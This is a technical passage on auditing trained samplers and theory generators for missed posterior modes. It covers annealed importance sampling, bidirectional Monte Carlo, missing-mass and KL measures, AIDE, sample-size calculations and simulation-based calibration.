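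AIS never discards a particle, but it can miss a mode in another way. Neal tested it on a six-dimensional distribution with two peaks. The narrower peak held two thirds of the probability but had almost no influence until the power was close to 1. By then the moves could no longer cross between the peaks, so only 27 of 1,000 particles ended in the narrower one.

Those 27 particles had weights high enough to make up for this. The estimate of Z was 0.000766, with a standard error of 0.000127, and the true value was 0.000744. Neal then considered a run with only 100 particles, which would have about a 7% chance of missing the narrower peak entirely. Using the first 100 particles that had ended in the other peak, Neal got an estimate of 0.000228, with a standard error of 0.000020. This estimate is less than a third of the true value, even though its small standard error suggests high precision.

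Doubling and quadrupling the number of stages did not bring more particles to the narrower peak. Neal concluded that only a better starting distribution or a better route to the target would help. An auditor would have the same difficulty with a theory whose advantages appear only when the data have nearly full influence.

### Bidirectional Monte Carlo

A run can raise its estimate of Z by finding probable theories, but an upper limit on Z requires evidence that no other probable theories exist. In *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) found a way to get an upper limit for simulated data. Their method uses the theory that produced the data, which is an exact draw from the posterior.

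To create such a dataset, an engineer draws a theory T* from the prior and then simulates data D from it. The probability of getting this pair is

P(T*) × P(D | T*) = P(D) × P(T* | D)

The right-hand side describes a different procedure, in which the engineer draws the data first and then draws a theory from the posterior given those data. Both procedures produce every pair of theory and data with the same probability. So given D, T* is an exact draw from the posterior, even if no sampler could have found it.

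The engineer then runs AIS backwards. The chain starts at T*, and the power falls in stages from 1 to 0, with MCMC moves in between. Each stage multiplies the chain's weight by P(D | T)^−(λ_t − λ_{t−1}), the reciprocal of the forward weight. The average final weight is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z. Its reciprocal is an estimate of Z whose logarithm is too high on average, again by Jensen's inequality. Bidirectional Monte Carlo combines forward and backward runs to place log Z between a lower and an upper estimate. SMC can run backwards in a similar way.

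These bounds hold on average, so a single pair of runs can fail to bracket the true value. *Open CDLM* (2026), which applies a related identity to texts generated by a language model, includes the same warning. In the six-theory example, B would have produced a quarter of the simulated datasets that are identical to this one. If the moves never lead into or out of B, a backward run gives an estimate of 25,000 when it starts at B and 75 when it starts at any other theory. So if the forward run also misses B, the two estimates agree three times out of four, and both are wrong. In the remaining cases, the gap between 75 and 25,000 exposes the problem. Engineers should therefore repeat the test on many simulated datasets. If each of ten datasets has a hidden mode with a quarter of the posterior, the probability that none of the backward runs starts in one is about 6%.

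Grosse and colleagues used the method to measure the accuracy of standard estimators on three statistical models. One sorts data points into clusters, one approximates a table of numbers as the product of two smaller tables, and one describes each data point by a set of yes-or-no attributes. Each dataset had 50 data points with 25 measurements each. The longest forward and backward AIS runs agreed to within 1 nat on all three models, and they took the average of the two estimates as the true value. An error of 1 nat in log Z, which is a natural logarithm, is a factor of about 2.7 in Z. They considered an estimator accurate if its typical error was below 10 nats, which is enough to tell the three kinds of model apart.

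| Model | AIS: typical error and time | SMC: typical error and time |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 7.0 nats in 38 seconds | 4.6 nats in 10 seconds |
| Product of two tables | 8.6 nats in 1.6 seconds | Never below 10 nats |
| Yes-or-no attributes | 7.5 nats in 16.5 minutes | 11.9 nats in 20.5 minutes, 4.7 nats in 69 minutes |

The SMC runs used a single particle and added the data points one at a time, so they don't show what resampling a large population can do. Drawing from the prior and averaging the likelihoods, with no intermediate stages, vastly underestimated Z on the cluster model, and running it over 100 times longer barely helped. Combining 25 runs made little difference unless the individual runs were accurate. Grosse and colleagues therefore recommend using a fixed amount of computation for a few careful runs instead of many rough ones.

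An audit needs much greater accuracy. Losing B, a quarter of the posterior, changes log Z by only 0.29 nats, while an error of 4.6 nats changes Z by a factor of 100. Even agreement to within 1 nat would not reveal the loss. A sampler could pass the test that Grosse and colleagues set and still be far too imprecise to measure the generator's omissions through Z, although it might find some of the missing theories.

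The method also measures the quality of the samples. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from one distribution to another is the average log ratio of the first's probability to the second's, over draws from the first. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, use forward and backward AIS runs to compute a value that is, on average, an upper bound on the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between a sampler's output and the posterior. They also provide a protocol for checking whether results on simulated data are relevant to a real dataset, and build it into WebPPL and Stan, two programming languages for statistical models.

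Such a check matters because real data have no known exact draw, and simulated data can be too easy. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams fixed settings such as the noise level by hand, because drawing them from a broad prior usually produced datasets whose structure was either undetectable or obvious. A prior that favours brevity could cause a similar problem for a theory generator, because most theories drawn from it would be short, and a sampler that recovers short theories may still fail on long ones.

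### Language models

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues applied these methods to language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). Each particle is an unfinished text that grows one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The target probability of a finished text is proportional to its probability under the language model times a score, such as the probability that a classifier would call it toxic. An unfinished text has no score yet, so Zhao and colleagues trained neural networks, called twist functions, to predict how well it will eventually score. The algorithm uses these predictions to decide which texts to copy.

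In one test, the goal was to sample toxic stories from a small model trained on children's stories. A story qualified if a classifier was more than 99% sure it was toxic. Drawing stories until one qualified could take hundreds of thousands of attempts for a single exact sample. Importance sampling from the original model generally found no qualifying stories. When SMC used the twist functions to guide resampling, it eventually produced upper and lower bounds on log Z that were close together. Using the twist functions to choose the tokens as well gave the same result with far fewer particles.

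Zhao and colleagues also used the bounds to evaluate trained samplers, which is close to what an auditor of a theory generator wants to do. In one task, the sampler filled in the first 15 tokens of a text, given the next ten. The language model had written all 25, so its first 15 tokens were an exact draw from the posterior. Zhao and colleagues averaged the KL divergences, in nats, over 2,000 such texts. The table compares samplers trained with two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and DPG, and one that uses twist functions trained by their proposed method.

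| Sampler | KL divergence, averaged over its own samples | KL divergence, averaged over exact samples |
|---|---|---|
| DPG | 13.3 | 4.9 |
| PPO | 19.4 | 14.1 |
| Twist functions | 23.9 | 8.9 |

PPO has a lower divergence than the twist functions when each is measured over its own samples, but a much higher one when both are measured over exact samples. Only the average over exact samples heavily penalises a sampler for leaving something out. The generator that never proposes B has a divergence of 0.29 nats over its own proposals but an infinite divergence over exact draws from the posterior, because a quarter of those draws are B.

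The twist functions are trained networks, so this form of SMC is not an untrained reference. The final weights still use the true score, which keeps the estimate of Z unbiased. But if a twist function assigns too low a value to the opening of an important text, resampling will tend to discard that text before it is finished.

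## Measuring what the generator missed

A reference sampler such as MCMC or SMC gives the engineer a second set of theories to compare with the generator's proposals. The comparison needs a measure that detects theories the generator missed, and several common measures do not. In the six-theory example, the generator never proposes B, but some of these measures still give it a perfect score.

### Missing mass

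The engineer first sorts the theories into groups, such as modes or sets of theories with the same meaning. Let p be a group's posterior probability and q the probability that the generator proposes a theory from it. Xu defines the missing mass as

M = ∑ over groups of max(p − q, 0)

The only groups that contribute to M are those the generator proposes too rarely. The p's and the q's each add up to 1, so the total shortfall on these groups equals the total excess on the others. M is therefore the total variation distance between the two distributions over groups.

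If the theories within each group agree on whether an action would cause harm, M is also an upper bound on the error in the probability of harm estimated from the generator's proposals. The generator that never proposes B reaches this bound, because its M is 0.25 and it underestimates the probability of harm by 0.25.

Xu divides M into two parts. Support loss is the sum of p over the groups the generator never proposes. Weight misallocation is the sum of max(p − q, 0) over the groups it does propose. The generator that never proposes B has only support loss. Suppose another generator proposes B 5% of the time and divides the other 95% among the remaining theories in proportion to their scores. Its M is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, all weight misallocation.

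In practice, the boundary between the two parts depends on the number of draws, because Xu counts a group as unvisited if no draw from the sampler lands in it.

### Tests that use only the generator's proposals

The effective sample size is a common check on trained samplers. Each proposed theory T has a weight w(T) = score(T) / q(T), where q(T) is the generator's probability of proposing T. The effective sample size is calculated from these weights as in SMC, then divided by the number of draws to give a rate, which is 1 if all the weights are equal.

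Now suppose that the generator covers only some of the theories, which together hold a share ω of the posterior, but reproduces their relative probabilities exactly. Then q(T) = p(T) / ω for each theory it covers, and the weight is

w(T) = Z × p(T) / (p(T) / ω) = Zω

The weight is the same for every theory the generator can propose, so the rate is exactly 1. The rate doesn't depend on ω, the share of the posterior that the generator covers, so it would be 1 even if ω were only 1%. In the six-theory example, every weight is 75 and the rate is 1, although the generator misses a quarter of the posterior.

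Xu proves that if the generator's probabilities for the theories it covers are within a factor of e^δ of the right ones, the rate is at least e^(−4δ). With errors of up to about 5%, the rate is at least 0.82, however much the generator misses.

Xu confirmed this on a 16-dimensional distribution with eight modes. A sampler that reproduced only one mode had a rate of about 0.99, although it missed 87% of the probability. Samplers that Xu trained in the ordinary way had the same problem. They reached only two of the eight modes and missed 78% to 87% of the probability, but their rates were between 0.91 and 0.97.

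The rate does respond to misallocation. For the generator that proposes B 5% of the time, B's weight is 25 / 0.05 = 500 and the other weights are about 79, which gives a rate of about 0.54. But the rate falls only if B appears among the draws. A sample of 20 has a 36% chance of missing B, in which case the rate is 1.

Researchers who train GFlowNets often use simpler measures. One is the number of high-scoring objects found during training. Another is the average score of the network's samples divided by the average score of exact samples, capped at 1. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) shows that such measures do not reliably track whether the network has learned the right distribution. In the six-theory example, exact samples have an average score of 26.0 and the generator's proposals have an average of 26.4, so the generator gets the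 maximum mark of 1 on the second measure even though it never proposes B.

A low training loss is also weak evidence. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove that

KL(p, q) + KL(q, p) ≤ c × √(2 × r × loss)

Here KL(p, q) is the KL divergence from the posterior to the generator, and KL(q, p) is the divergence in the other direction. For a loss measured over complete construction routes, c is at most 2. The ratio r is large if the generator's errors lie on routes that training rarely visits. Suppose half of the disagreement lies on one route that training visits one time in a million. Then r is 500,000, and even a loss of 0.001 guarantees only that the two divergences add up to less than about 63 nats, which is too weak a bound to be useful. If training never visits the route, r is infinite.

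### Comparing estimates of the normalising constant

The generator's weights also provide an estimate of Z, which the engineer can compare with an independent estimate from SMC. The average weight over the generator's proposals has the expected value

∑ q(T) × score(T) / q(T) = ∑ score(T) = Z × (1 − support loss)

where both sums run over the theories that the generator can propose. The engineer therefore estimates the support loss as

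1 − (generator's estimate of Z) / (reference's estimate of Z)

For the generator that never proposes B, this is 1 − 75/100 = 0.25, which is correct.

The same formula shows why the comparison fails to detect misallocation. q(T) cancels in the sum, so its size doesn't matter as long as it isn't zero. The generator that proposes B 5% of the time has an expected weight of 0.95 × 78.9 + 0.05 × 500 = 100, so the gap is zero although M is 0.20. A generator that proposed A almost every time and the other five theories very rarely would have an M of nearly 0.60, and the expected gap would still be zero. More computation does not help, because the exact values of both quantities are equal.

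With a limited number of draws, however, very rare proposals behave like missing ones. If the generator proposes B once in a million draws, the average weight equals 100 only because B has a weight of 25 million when it appears. A typical sample of 1,000 draws contains no B and gives an estimate of 75. Comparing this estimate with the reference then reveals the omission, provided the reference has found B.

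Xu tested the comparison on samplers with known faults. Each sampler was accurate within every mode it reached, but Xu changed how often it visited each mode. Some visited all modes equally often, some exaggerated the differences between them, and some also left out the lightest quarter of the modes. The targets were the distribution with eight modes and another with 32. The table gives the results for five of the samplers.

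| Sampler | Support loss | Misallocation | Effective sample size rate | Missing share according to SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 modes, all equally often | 0 | 0.180 | 0.843 | 0.000 |
| 8 modes, lightest quarter left out, otherwise exact | 0.104 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.058 |
| 32 modes, all equally often | 0 | 0.637 | 0.144 | 0.000 |
| 32 modes, differences exaggerated | 0 | 0.540 | 0.013 | 0.000 |
| 32 modes, lightest quarter left out, others equally often | 0.008 | 0.575 | 0.190 | 0.000 |

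In all twelve cases where the sampler reached every mode, the comparison with SMC indicated that nothing was missing, even when 64% of the probability was misallocated. The effective sample size rate fell sharply in the worst of these cases, but it was a perfect 1.000 for a sampler that had lost the lightest modes, which held 10% of the probability. The two tests therefore complement each other. However, SMC's estimate of Z was too imprecise to measure the lost support well, and the comparison detected little more than half of that 10%.

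Both kinds of error occur in trained samplers. Xu trained the same kind of network on the 32-mode target with two settings for limiting its gradients. With one setting, the network reached a single mode and had a support loss of 0.569. With the other, it reached all 32 but misallocated 0.559. Neither test would have worked on these networks, because they produce samples without giving their probabilities.

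### Scoring the reference's theories under the generator

The engineer can avoid both problems by taking theories from the reference sampler and computing how likely the generator was to propose each one. For a theory T, the log ratio is

log p(T) − log q(T) = log score(T) − log Z − log q(T)

The average of log(p/q) over draws from the posterior p is the forward KL divergence, KL(p, q). If the generator proposes B once in a million draws and is otherwise exact, the forward divergence is 2.9 nats, while the reverse divergence, KL(q, p), is only 0.29 nats.

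*Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) recommends measures based on draws from the target for detecting lost modes. One is the evidence upper bound, which is the average of log(score / q) over such draws and equals log Z + KL(p, q). The same average over the generator's proposals is the evidence lower bound, log Z − KL(q, p). Subtracting the lower bound from the upper one cancels log Z and leaves the sum of the two divergences, which is about 3.2 nats in this example.

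Blessing and colleagues also use a forward version of the effective sample size, which equals Z divided by the average weight over draws from the target. For the generator that never proposes B, the forward version is zero because B's weight is infinite, whereas the ordinary version is 1. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) points out that the forward version can detect lost modes, but that draws from the target may take a great deal of computation, though an audit needs these draws anyway.

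A KL divergence is hard to convert into a share of the posterior. With an estimate of Z, the engineer can compute p(T) = score(T) / Z and then estimate M directly by averaging max(1 − q(T)/p(T), 0) over the reference's draws. This treats each theory as its own group. For the generator that proposes B 5% of the time, the quantity being averaged is 0.8 for B and 0 for every other theory. B makes up a quarter of the draws, so the average is 0.20, which is the correct M.

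Testing a generator only on theories it produced may not reveal the ones it missed. Deleu trained a GFlowNet on causal graphs with 20 variables, drew 1,000 graphs from it and plotted the logarithm of each graph's probability against the logarithm of its score. The slope was close to 1, as it should be. But Deleu warns that because all the graphs came from the GFlowNet, the result shows only that it is accurate around the modes it had captured. In the six-theory example, the same plot would be perfect for A, C, D, E and F, but B would not be on it. Adding the reference's theories to the plot would reveal that B was missing.

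None of these measures can detect a theory that the reference sampler has missed too, because such a theory is never among the draws.

### Estimating the generator's probability for a theory

The scoring tests need q(T). If the generator writes its theories as text, q(T) for a particular wording is the product of the probabilities it assigned to each successive token. For a GFlowNet, q(T) is the sum of the probabilities of every route that leads to T. The network can add the arrows of a causal graph in any order, so a graph with K arrows has K! routes, or about 3.6 million for ten arrows.

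*Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling* (2022) estimates this sum by sampling. The method starts from the finished object and undoes one step at a time at random until nothing is left. It then computes the probability that the generator would follow the same route forwards and divides it by the probability of picking that route backwards. The average of this ratio over many routes is an unbiased estimate of q(T). If the method removes arrows uniformly at random, every backward route has probability 1/K!, so the estimate is K! times the average forward probability.

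This estimate can vary greatly, as Deleu notes. Suppose a graph has three arrows, which the generator can add in six orders. One order has a probability of 0.3 and the other five have 0.001 each, so q is 0.305. An engineer who samples one order at random gets an estimate of 6 × 0.001 = 0.006 five times out of six, and 1.8 the other time. The estimate is therefore usually about 50 times too low, which would make a graph the generator often proposes look like one it missed. Underestimating q also inflates the forward KL divergence.

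Deleu first searches for the most probable routes, adds up their probabilities exactly, and samples only from the rest. The estimate remains unbiased but varies less. For very small problems, a computer can instead calculate q for every graph at once by passing probability forwards through the whole network of partial graphs. Deleu did this for all 29,281 graphs with five variables, but the method becomes impractical at about seven variables.

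### Comparing frequencies and two-sample tests

If q(T) isn't available, the engineer can estimate M by counting. For each group, the engineer finds the share of the reference's draws and the share of the generator's proposals that fall in it, then adds up the positive differences across groups. This method doesn't require Z either, and it detects both support loss and misallocation.

Random noise makes this estimate too high on average, because differences in either direction add to it. If both samplers drew perfectly from the six-theory posterior, the true M would be zero, but the estimate would average about 0.11 with 100 draws from each and about 0.01 with 10,000. Xu avoids reference draws by estimating each mode's probability from its height and curvature, but this method can't be used on a space of graphs or programs, which has no curvature.

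Counting whole theories is impractical if there are so many that few appear twice. Deleu instead compares simple features, such as how often each arrow appears or how often a chain of arrows leads from one variable to another. But all these frequencies can match even if the theories do not. Suppose half of the posterior lies on a graph with two particular arrows and half on a graph with neither. A generator that always includes exactly one of the two arrows, each half the time, matches both arrow frequencies but never produces a correct graph, so its M is 1.

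Two-sample tests compare the sets of draws more generally. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two theories are:

MMD² = average k(generator, generator) + average k(reference, reference) − 2 × average k(generator, reference)

Each average runs over pairs of independent draws from the sources in brackets. If k is 1 for theories in the same group and 0 otherwise, MMD² is the sum of (p − q)² over the groups. This sum is about 0.084 for the generator that never proposes B. If the kernel depended only on a theory's length, the test would not detect that B was missing whenever the generator's other theories had the right mix of lengths.

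The engineer can test whether a discrepancy could be due to chance by shuffling the draws between the two sets many times and counting how often the discrepancy is at least as large as the original. This test assumes independent draws, but successive MCMC draws are correlated, so the engineer has to keep only widely spaced draws first or the test will give too many false positives.

In a classifier two-sample test, the engineer trains a classifier on some of the draws to tell which sampler each came from, then measures its accuracy on the rest. With equal numbers of draws from each sampler, the best possible accuracy is (1 + M) / 2, where M is computed with each theory as its own group. This accuracy is 50% if the distributions are identical and 62.5% for the generator that never proposes B. The most a classifier can learn about B is that it always comes from the reference.

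Using a classifier brings a trained network back into the audit. If the classifier uses the generator's internal representation of theories, for example, it may be unable to distinguish B from A. High accuracy on new draws is good evidence that the distributions differ, however the engineer trained the classifier. An accuracy of 50% could mean that the distributions match or that the classifier is poor.

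*A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that both tests could tell a collapsed distribution from a complete one, given a suitable kernel or a well-trained classifier. When an overly simple model was fitted to a target with several modes by minimising each distance in turn, it settled in the largest mode both times. A lower score than other models therefore does not show that a model covers the whole target.

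### AIDE

A reference sampler such as SMC doesn't give the exact probability of producing each theory, because that probability depends on all the random choices the sampler could have made. *AIDE* (Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka, 2017) estimates these probabilities. It compares a "target" sampler with a slower "gold-standard" sampler that the engineer trusts, and estimates the sum of the KL divergences between them in both directions.

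If the target is a generator with a known q(T) and the gold standard is SMC, a basic version works as follows:

1. Run SMC, pick one theory T from its final population and record the run's estimate of Z, called Ẑ. Compute log(score(T) / Ẑ) − log q(T).
2. Draw a theory T′ from the generator. Run SMC again, but force one particle to follow a path that ends at T′. Record this run's estimate, Ẑ′, and compute log q(T′) − log(score(T′) / Ẑ′).
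3. Repeat both steps many times, average the results of each and add the two averages.

score(T) / Ẑ and score(T′) / Ẑ′ stand in for SMC's unknown probabilities of producing T and T′. If q(T) is also unknown, AIDE needs a similar estimate for the generator, which requires reconstructing random choices that could have led to T. The backward routes used to estimate a GFlowNet's probabilities provide this reconstruction.

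Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka prove that AIDE's estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true sum. A high estimate can therefore mean that the samplers differ or that the reconstruction is poor. Reconstruction is poor for ordinary MCMC because a chain usually starts far from the posterior and it is hard to work out how it reached a given theory. For this reason, they do not consider AIDE practical for measuring the accuracy of MCMC.

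One test of AIDE used a posterior with two modes and compared a sampler that covered both with another whose proposals missed one. Judging by the estimates of log Z, the faulty sampler seemed to have nearly converged, but AIDE detected the missing mode. A second test, on a model that sorts data into clusters, included an algorithm that sampled from the prior and ignored the data. This algorithm looked accurate when judged by the average number of clusters, which was about right, but AIDE showed that it was inaccurate.

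AIDE measures a sampler's distance from the gold standard, not from the posterior. In a problem where exact sampling was possible, Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka got nearly the same results using a good SMC sampler as the gold standard as they did using exact draws. But if the gold standard and the sampler being tested both missed the same theory, the estimated divergence could be close to zero. Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka concede that trust in a gold standard will rest partly on subjective assumptions. They suggest first testing it on simulated data with the bidirectional method of Grosse, Ancha and Roy.

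### Theories that differ only in form

The value of M depends on how the engineer groups the theories. Suppose that A has two wordings, each with a posterior probability of 0.20, and that the generator always uses the first. If the engineer treats the wordings as separate theories, the second counts as missing and M rises from 0.25 to 0.45, even though the generator proposes A more than often enough.

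Groups that are too broad cause the opposite error. If the engineer puts A and B in one group, the group's posterior probability is 0.65 and the generator's probability for it is 0.533, so M falls to about 0.12. If all six theories are in one group, M is zero. Merging groups never increases M, because a surplus in one can cancel a shortfall in the other.

Arbitrary names are the simplest case. Kucharský and Bürkner (2025), in *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models*, describe label switching in models that sort data into clusters, where renumbering the clusters leaves the likelihood unchanged. Five clusters can be numbered in 120 ways. If the reference used every numbering equally often, a good generator that always numbered clusters from smallest to largest would appear to miss about 99% of the posterior. The engineer can prevent this by using the same rule to renumber the clusters in both sets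 of draws. Theories with unnamed hidden causes need the same treatment.

Symmetry can also bias the generator itself. *Baking Symmetry into GFlowNets* (2024) gives an example in which attaching a new node to any of three existing nodes produces the same graph. If the training method treats these as three different steps, it makes the flow into that graph three times too large. Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, show that these errors are systematic. Networks that build graphs node by node generate too few symmetric graphs, while those that assemble larger fragments use symmetric fragments too often. More than half of the molecules in one standard dataset have some symmetry. Kim and colleagues correct the bias by adjusting each finished graph's reward according to its number of symmetries. An auditor who groups identical graphs will find the bias, but has to sum the probabilities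 of all equivalent steps when computing q.

Causal graphs are harder because graphs that explain the data equally well can imply different effects for the same action. For example, X → Y → Z and Z → Y → X belong to the same Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that imply the same statistical dependencies. The engineer can treat the class as one theory if the system only predicts passive observations. But if the system is used to judge actions, treating the class as one theory would hide a generator's failure to propose one of the two graphs.

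In a study of 11 proteins, Deleu took 1,000 draws from each method and counted both the individual graphs and their classes. One trained method, BCD Nets, produced only two different graphs, each from a different class. Another, DiBS, produced many classes but rarely more than one graph from any of them, so counting classes alone would have made it look diverse. BCD Nets had the smallest average distance from the network that biologists had proposed, partly because its graphs had few arrows. Being close to one accepted network therefore does not show that a method covers the alternatives.

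The engineer can run each program on a fixed set of inputs and group the programs whose outputs are identical. This groups together the millions of programs that produce the same few sequences, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every input. Two programs might agree on all the test inputs and differ on the one action that causes harm, so the inputs should include the kinds of action that the system will have to judge. For theories in plain English, a language model could identify paraphrases, but it might treat an important difference as mere wording, and the audit would again depend on a trained network.

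### Confirming a single omission

A single visit to B is enough to show that the generator omits it, even without an accurate estimate of M. The engineer recomputes B's score to confirm that it is 62.5% of A's. In 1,000 proposals from the generator that never proposes B, A appears about 533 times, so B should appear about 333 times, and chance cannot explain its absence.

The engineer still has to check that the generator hasn't proposed B in another form. If it hasn't, the generator did miss B, regardless of how the reference found B. The scores of the six known theories add up to 100, so B holds at most 25% of the posterior, but it could hold much less if both samplers have missed other theories.

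## Choosing the audit instances and the number of draws

A confirmed omission shows that the generator fails on one dataset, but engineers also want to know how often it fails. They can't check every dataset because, as Kucharský and Bürkner note, rerunning MCMC on many datasets can quickly require too much computation. An audit therefore covers only a sample of datasets, called the audit instances. Engineers have to decide how many instances to check, how to choose them and how many draws to take on each.

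### Draws per instance

Suppose the generator leaves out theories that together hold a share m of the posterior. A single exact draw from the posterior misses all of them with probability 1 − m, so k independent draws miss them with probability (1 − m)^k. Setting this to 5% gives

k = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m), rounded up

B holds a quarter of the posterior, so the probability that 11 independent draws all miss it is 0.75^11 = 0.042. That gives 11 draws a better than 95% chance of finding B. An omission that holds only 1% of the posterior takes 299 draws to find with the same 95% chance.

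Those draws would include some omitted theory, but not necessarily the most important one. If the missing quarter consisted of 1,000 equally probable theories, 11 draws would probably include one of them. But if only one of the 1,000 predicted harm, finding it would take about 12,000 draws.

Real samplers rarely provide independent, exact draws. In the earlier SMC run with 1,000 particles, the formula gives almost no chance of missing B, but the true chance is 37% if no move leads to B. Xu gives a similar formula for a search that restarts from random points. If each restart reaches a mode with probability α, R restarts all miss it with probability (1 − α)^R. α depends on how easy the mode is to reach, and it can be tiny even for a mode that holds most of the posterior.

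Unless q(T) is available, the engineer also needs enough proposals from the generator to establish that a theory is missing. If B does not appear in 1,000 proposals, its probability under the generator is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

### Instances per audit

Let r be the fraction of instances on which the generator leaves out enough of the posterior to matter. If engineers choose n instances at random, the probability that the generator fails on none of them is (1 − r)^n. If the reference sampler is perfect and the audit finds no omissions that large, engineers can rule out a failure rate of r or higher with 95% confidence when n is at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r). This requires 59 instances for r = 5% and 299 for r = 1%.

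The reference sampler will overlook some omissions. If it finds a real one with probability d, each instance reveals a fault with probability r × d, and the engineers need

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r × d), rounded up

| Failure rate to rule out | d = 1 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

A real sampler has to complete its burn-in or all its stages before it provides even one good draw. Further draws then take little computation, so engineers might as well use several per instance. If every exact draw took the same computation, it would be better to use one draw on each of many instances. For example, suppose the generator misses a quarter of the posterior on 1% of instances. One draw on each of 1,100 instances has a 94% chance of finding an omission, while 11 draws on each of 100 instances have only a 62%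 chance.

### Estimating the detection rate with planted omissions

Engineers rarely know d, because it depends on omissions that nobody has found yet. They can estimate it by planting omissions of their own:

1. Choose an instance and a mode that the generator proposes on it.
2. Delete every theory in that mode from the generator's output, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.
3. Run the audit without telling the people who carry it out which mode is gone.
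4. Repeat this on many instances. The fraction of deleted modes that the audit finds is an estimate of d.

The reference sampler uses only the score, so deleting a mode doesn't affect its run, and one run can serve for several planted omissions. If the sampler starts from the generator's proposals, the engineers have to delete the mode from those too. They also can't pick modes from the reference's own results, because the audit would then find every one.

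If the audit finds 20 of 40 planted omissions, the estimate of d is 0.5, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.66. A cautious engineer would use 0.34, which raises the number of instances needed for r = 1% from 598 to 880.

The planted omissions should vary in size, because small ones can be harder to detect, as they were in Xu's comparison with SMC.

The estimate of d will probably be too high, because modes that the generator proposes may be easier to find than the ones it misses. Engineers can reduce this bias by also testing whether the reference finds probable theories taken from other sources, such as hypotheses that scientists have written down.

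### Kinds of instance

**Simulated data.** The theory that generated a simulated dataset is an exact draw from the posterior given that dataset, so engineers can check whether the generator proposes it without running a reference sampler. If the generator misses a quarter of the posterior on 1% of datasets, it will miss the generating theory on 0.25% of them, and 1,197 datasets give a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. These checks take little compute if q(T) is easy to compute. However, a generator trained on simulated data will probably perform best on data simulated the same way.

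Real data show how the generator performs in actual use, but nobody knows the correct posterior for them, so the reference sampler is most useful here.

For small problems, such as causal graphs with five variables, a computer can score every theory. The audit then measures the missing mass exactly, and engineers can also check the reference sampler. Small problems can't rule out omissions on larger ones, though, because the generator may leave out theories only when the problem is larger.

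Engineers can audit the decisions where a missing theory would do the most damage. Because these decisions aren't chosen at random, finding no failures among them doesn't establish the failure rate for other cases. Engineers need a separate random sample to estimate that rate.

Deliberate selection can also expose faults that come from a network's design. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (Ko and Domke, 2026) describes a network whose direct output is always a single Gaussian, so it can't represent two separate modes. A few datasets known to produce two modes would reveal this limitation, while a random sample might contain no such datasets.

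The cases that matter most may be too hard for the reference sampler. The database *posteriordb* (Magnusson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes high-quality reference draws for testing samplers, but some of its hardest posteriors, including ones with a combinatorial number of modes, have none because producing them is impossible or impractical.

Discarding the instances on which the reference sampler fails to converge can hide this problem. Suppose engineers choose 598 instances and discard 150. The generator could be faulty on all 150 without the audit detecting it. Engineers should report these instances as unresolved instead of replacing them with easier ones.

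### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a more general way to use simulated data. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests whether the generating theory looks like a typical draw from the generator:

1. Draw a theory T* from the prior and simulate a dataset from it.
2. Draw L theories from the generator for that dataset.
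3. Compute a test quantity, such as the likelihood, for all of these theories. The rank of T* is the number of the generator's theories with a lower value.
4. Repeat this for many datasets.

If the generator samples from the posterior, every rank from 0 to L is equally likely. Talts and colleagues point out that a single dataset is weak evidence, because an extreme draw can make a correct posterior look wrong or an overly wide posterior look right. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains that each simulated dataset supplies only one exact posterior draw, so the test has to combine many datasets.

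In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) extend SBC to discrete theories by breaking ties at random, and they recommend the likelihood as a test quantity. In the SMC example, B had a far higher likelihood than the other five theories, whose likelihoods were all equal. If a generator left out such a theory on every dataset, T* would have the top rank about 26% of the time with L = 99, instead of 1%.

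Whether a check detects a fault depends on the test quantity. Modrák and colleagues show that a sampler which ignores the data and returns the prior passes every test based on the parameters alone. Using the likelihood as the test quantity revealed this fault after a handful of simulations. It took about 20 simulations to detect a sampler that ignored one of three data points. When the sampler ignored one of 20, the discrepancy in the overall likelihood was still small after 1,000 simulations.

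Recent studies use SBC on a similar scale. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) reports a test with 1,000 new simulated datasets per task and 399 draws per dataset. The test showed that a trained network was clearly overconfident on one task.

Errors on different datasets can also cancel, so the ranks look uniform overall. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) recommends checking separate regions of the data to reveal such errors. Modrák and colleagues caution that this leaves fewer simulations for each region and creates multiple-testing problems.

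Averaging over the prior can also hide failures on the data people actually have. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the check for one observed dataset. This version draws a theory from the sampler's posterior for that dataset, simulates more data from the theory, and runs the sampler again on the two datasets together. The ranks should again be uniform.

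Säilynoja and colleagues wrote the same statistical model in two equivalent ways and sampled each version with MCMC. Ordinary SBC found no problem with either version in 500 rounds, but posterior SBC showed that each failed on one of two datasets. They also trained a network for each of two models of human decision-making, and both networks passed ordinary SBC. When they applied posterior SBC to two real datasets, it found minor errors in one network on one dataset and severe errors in the other network on both datasets.

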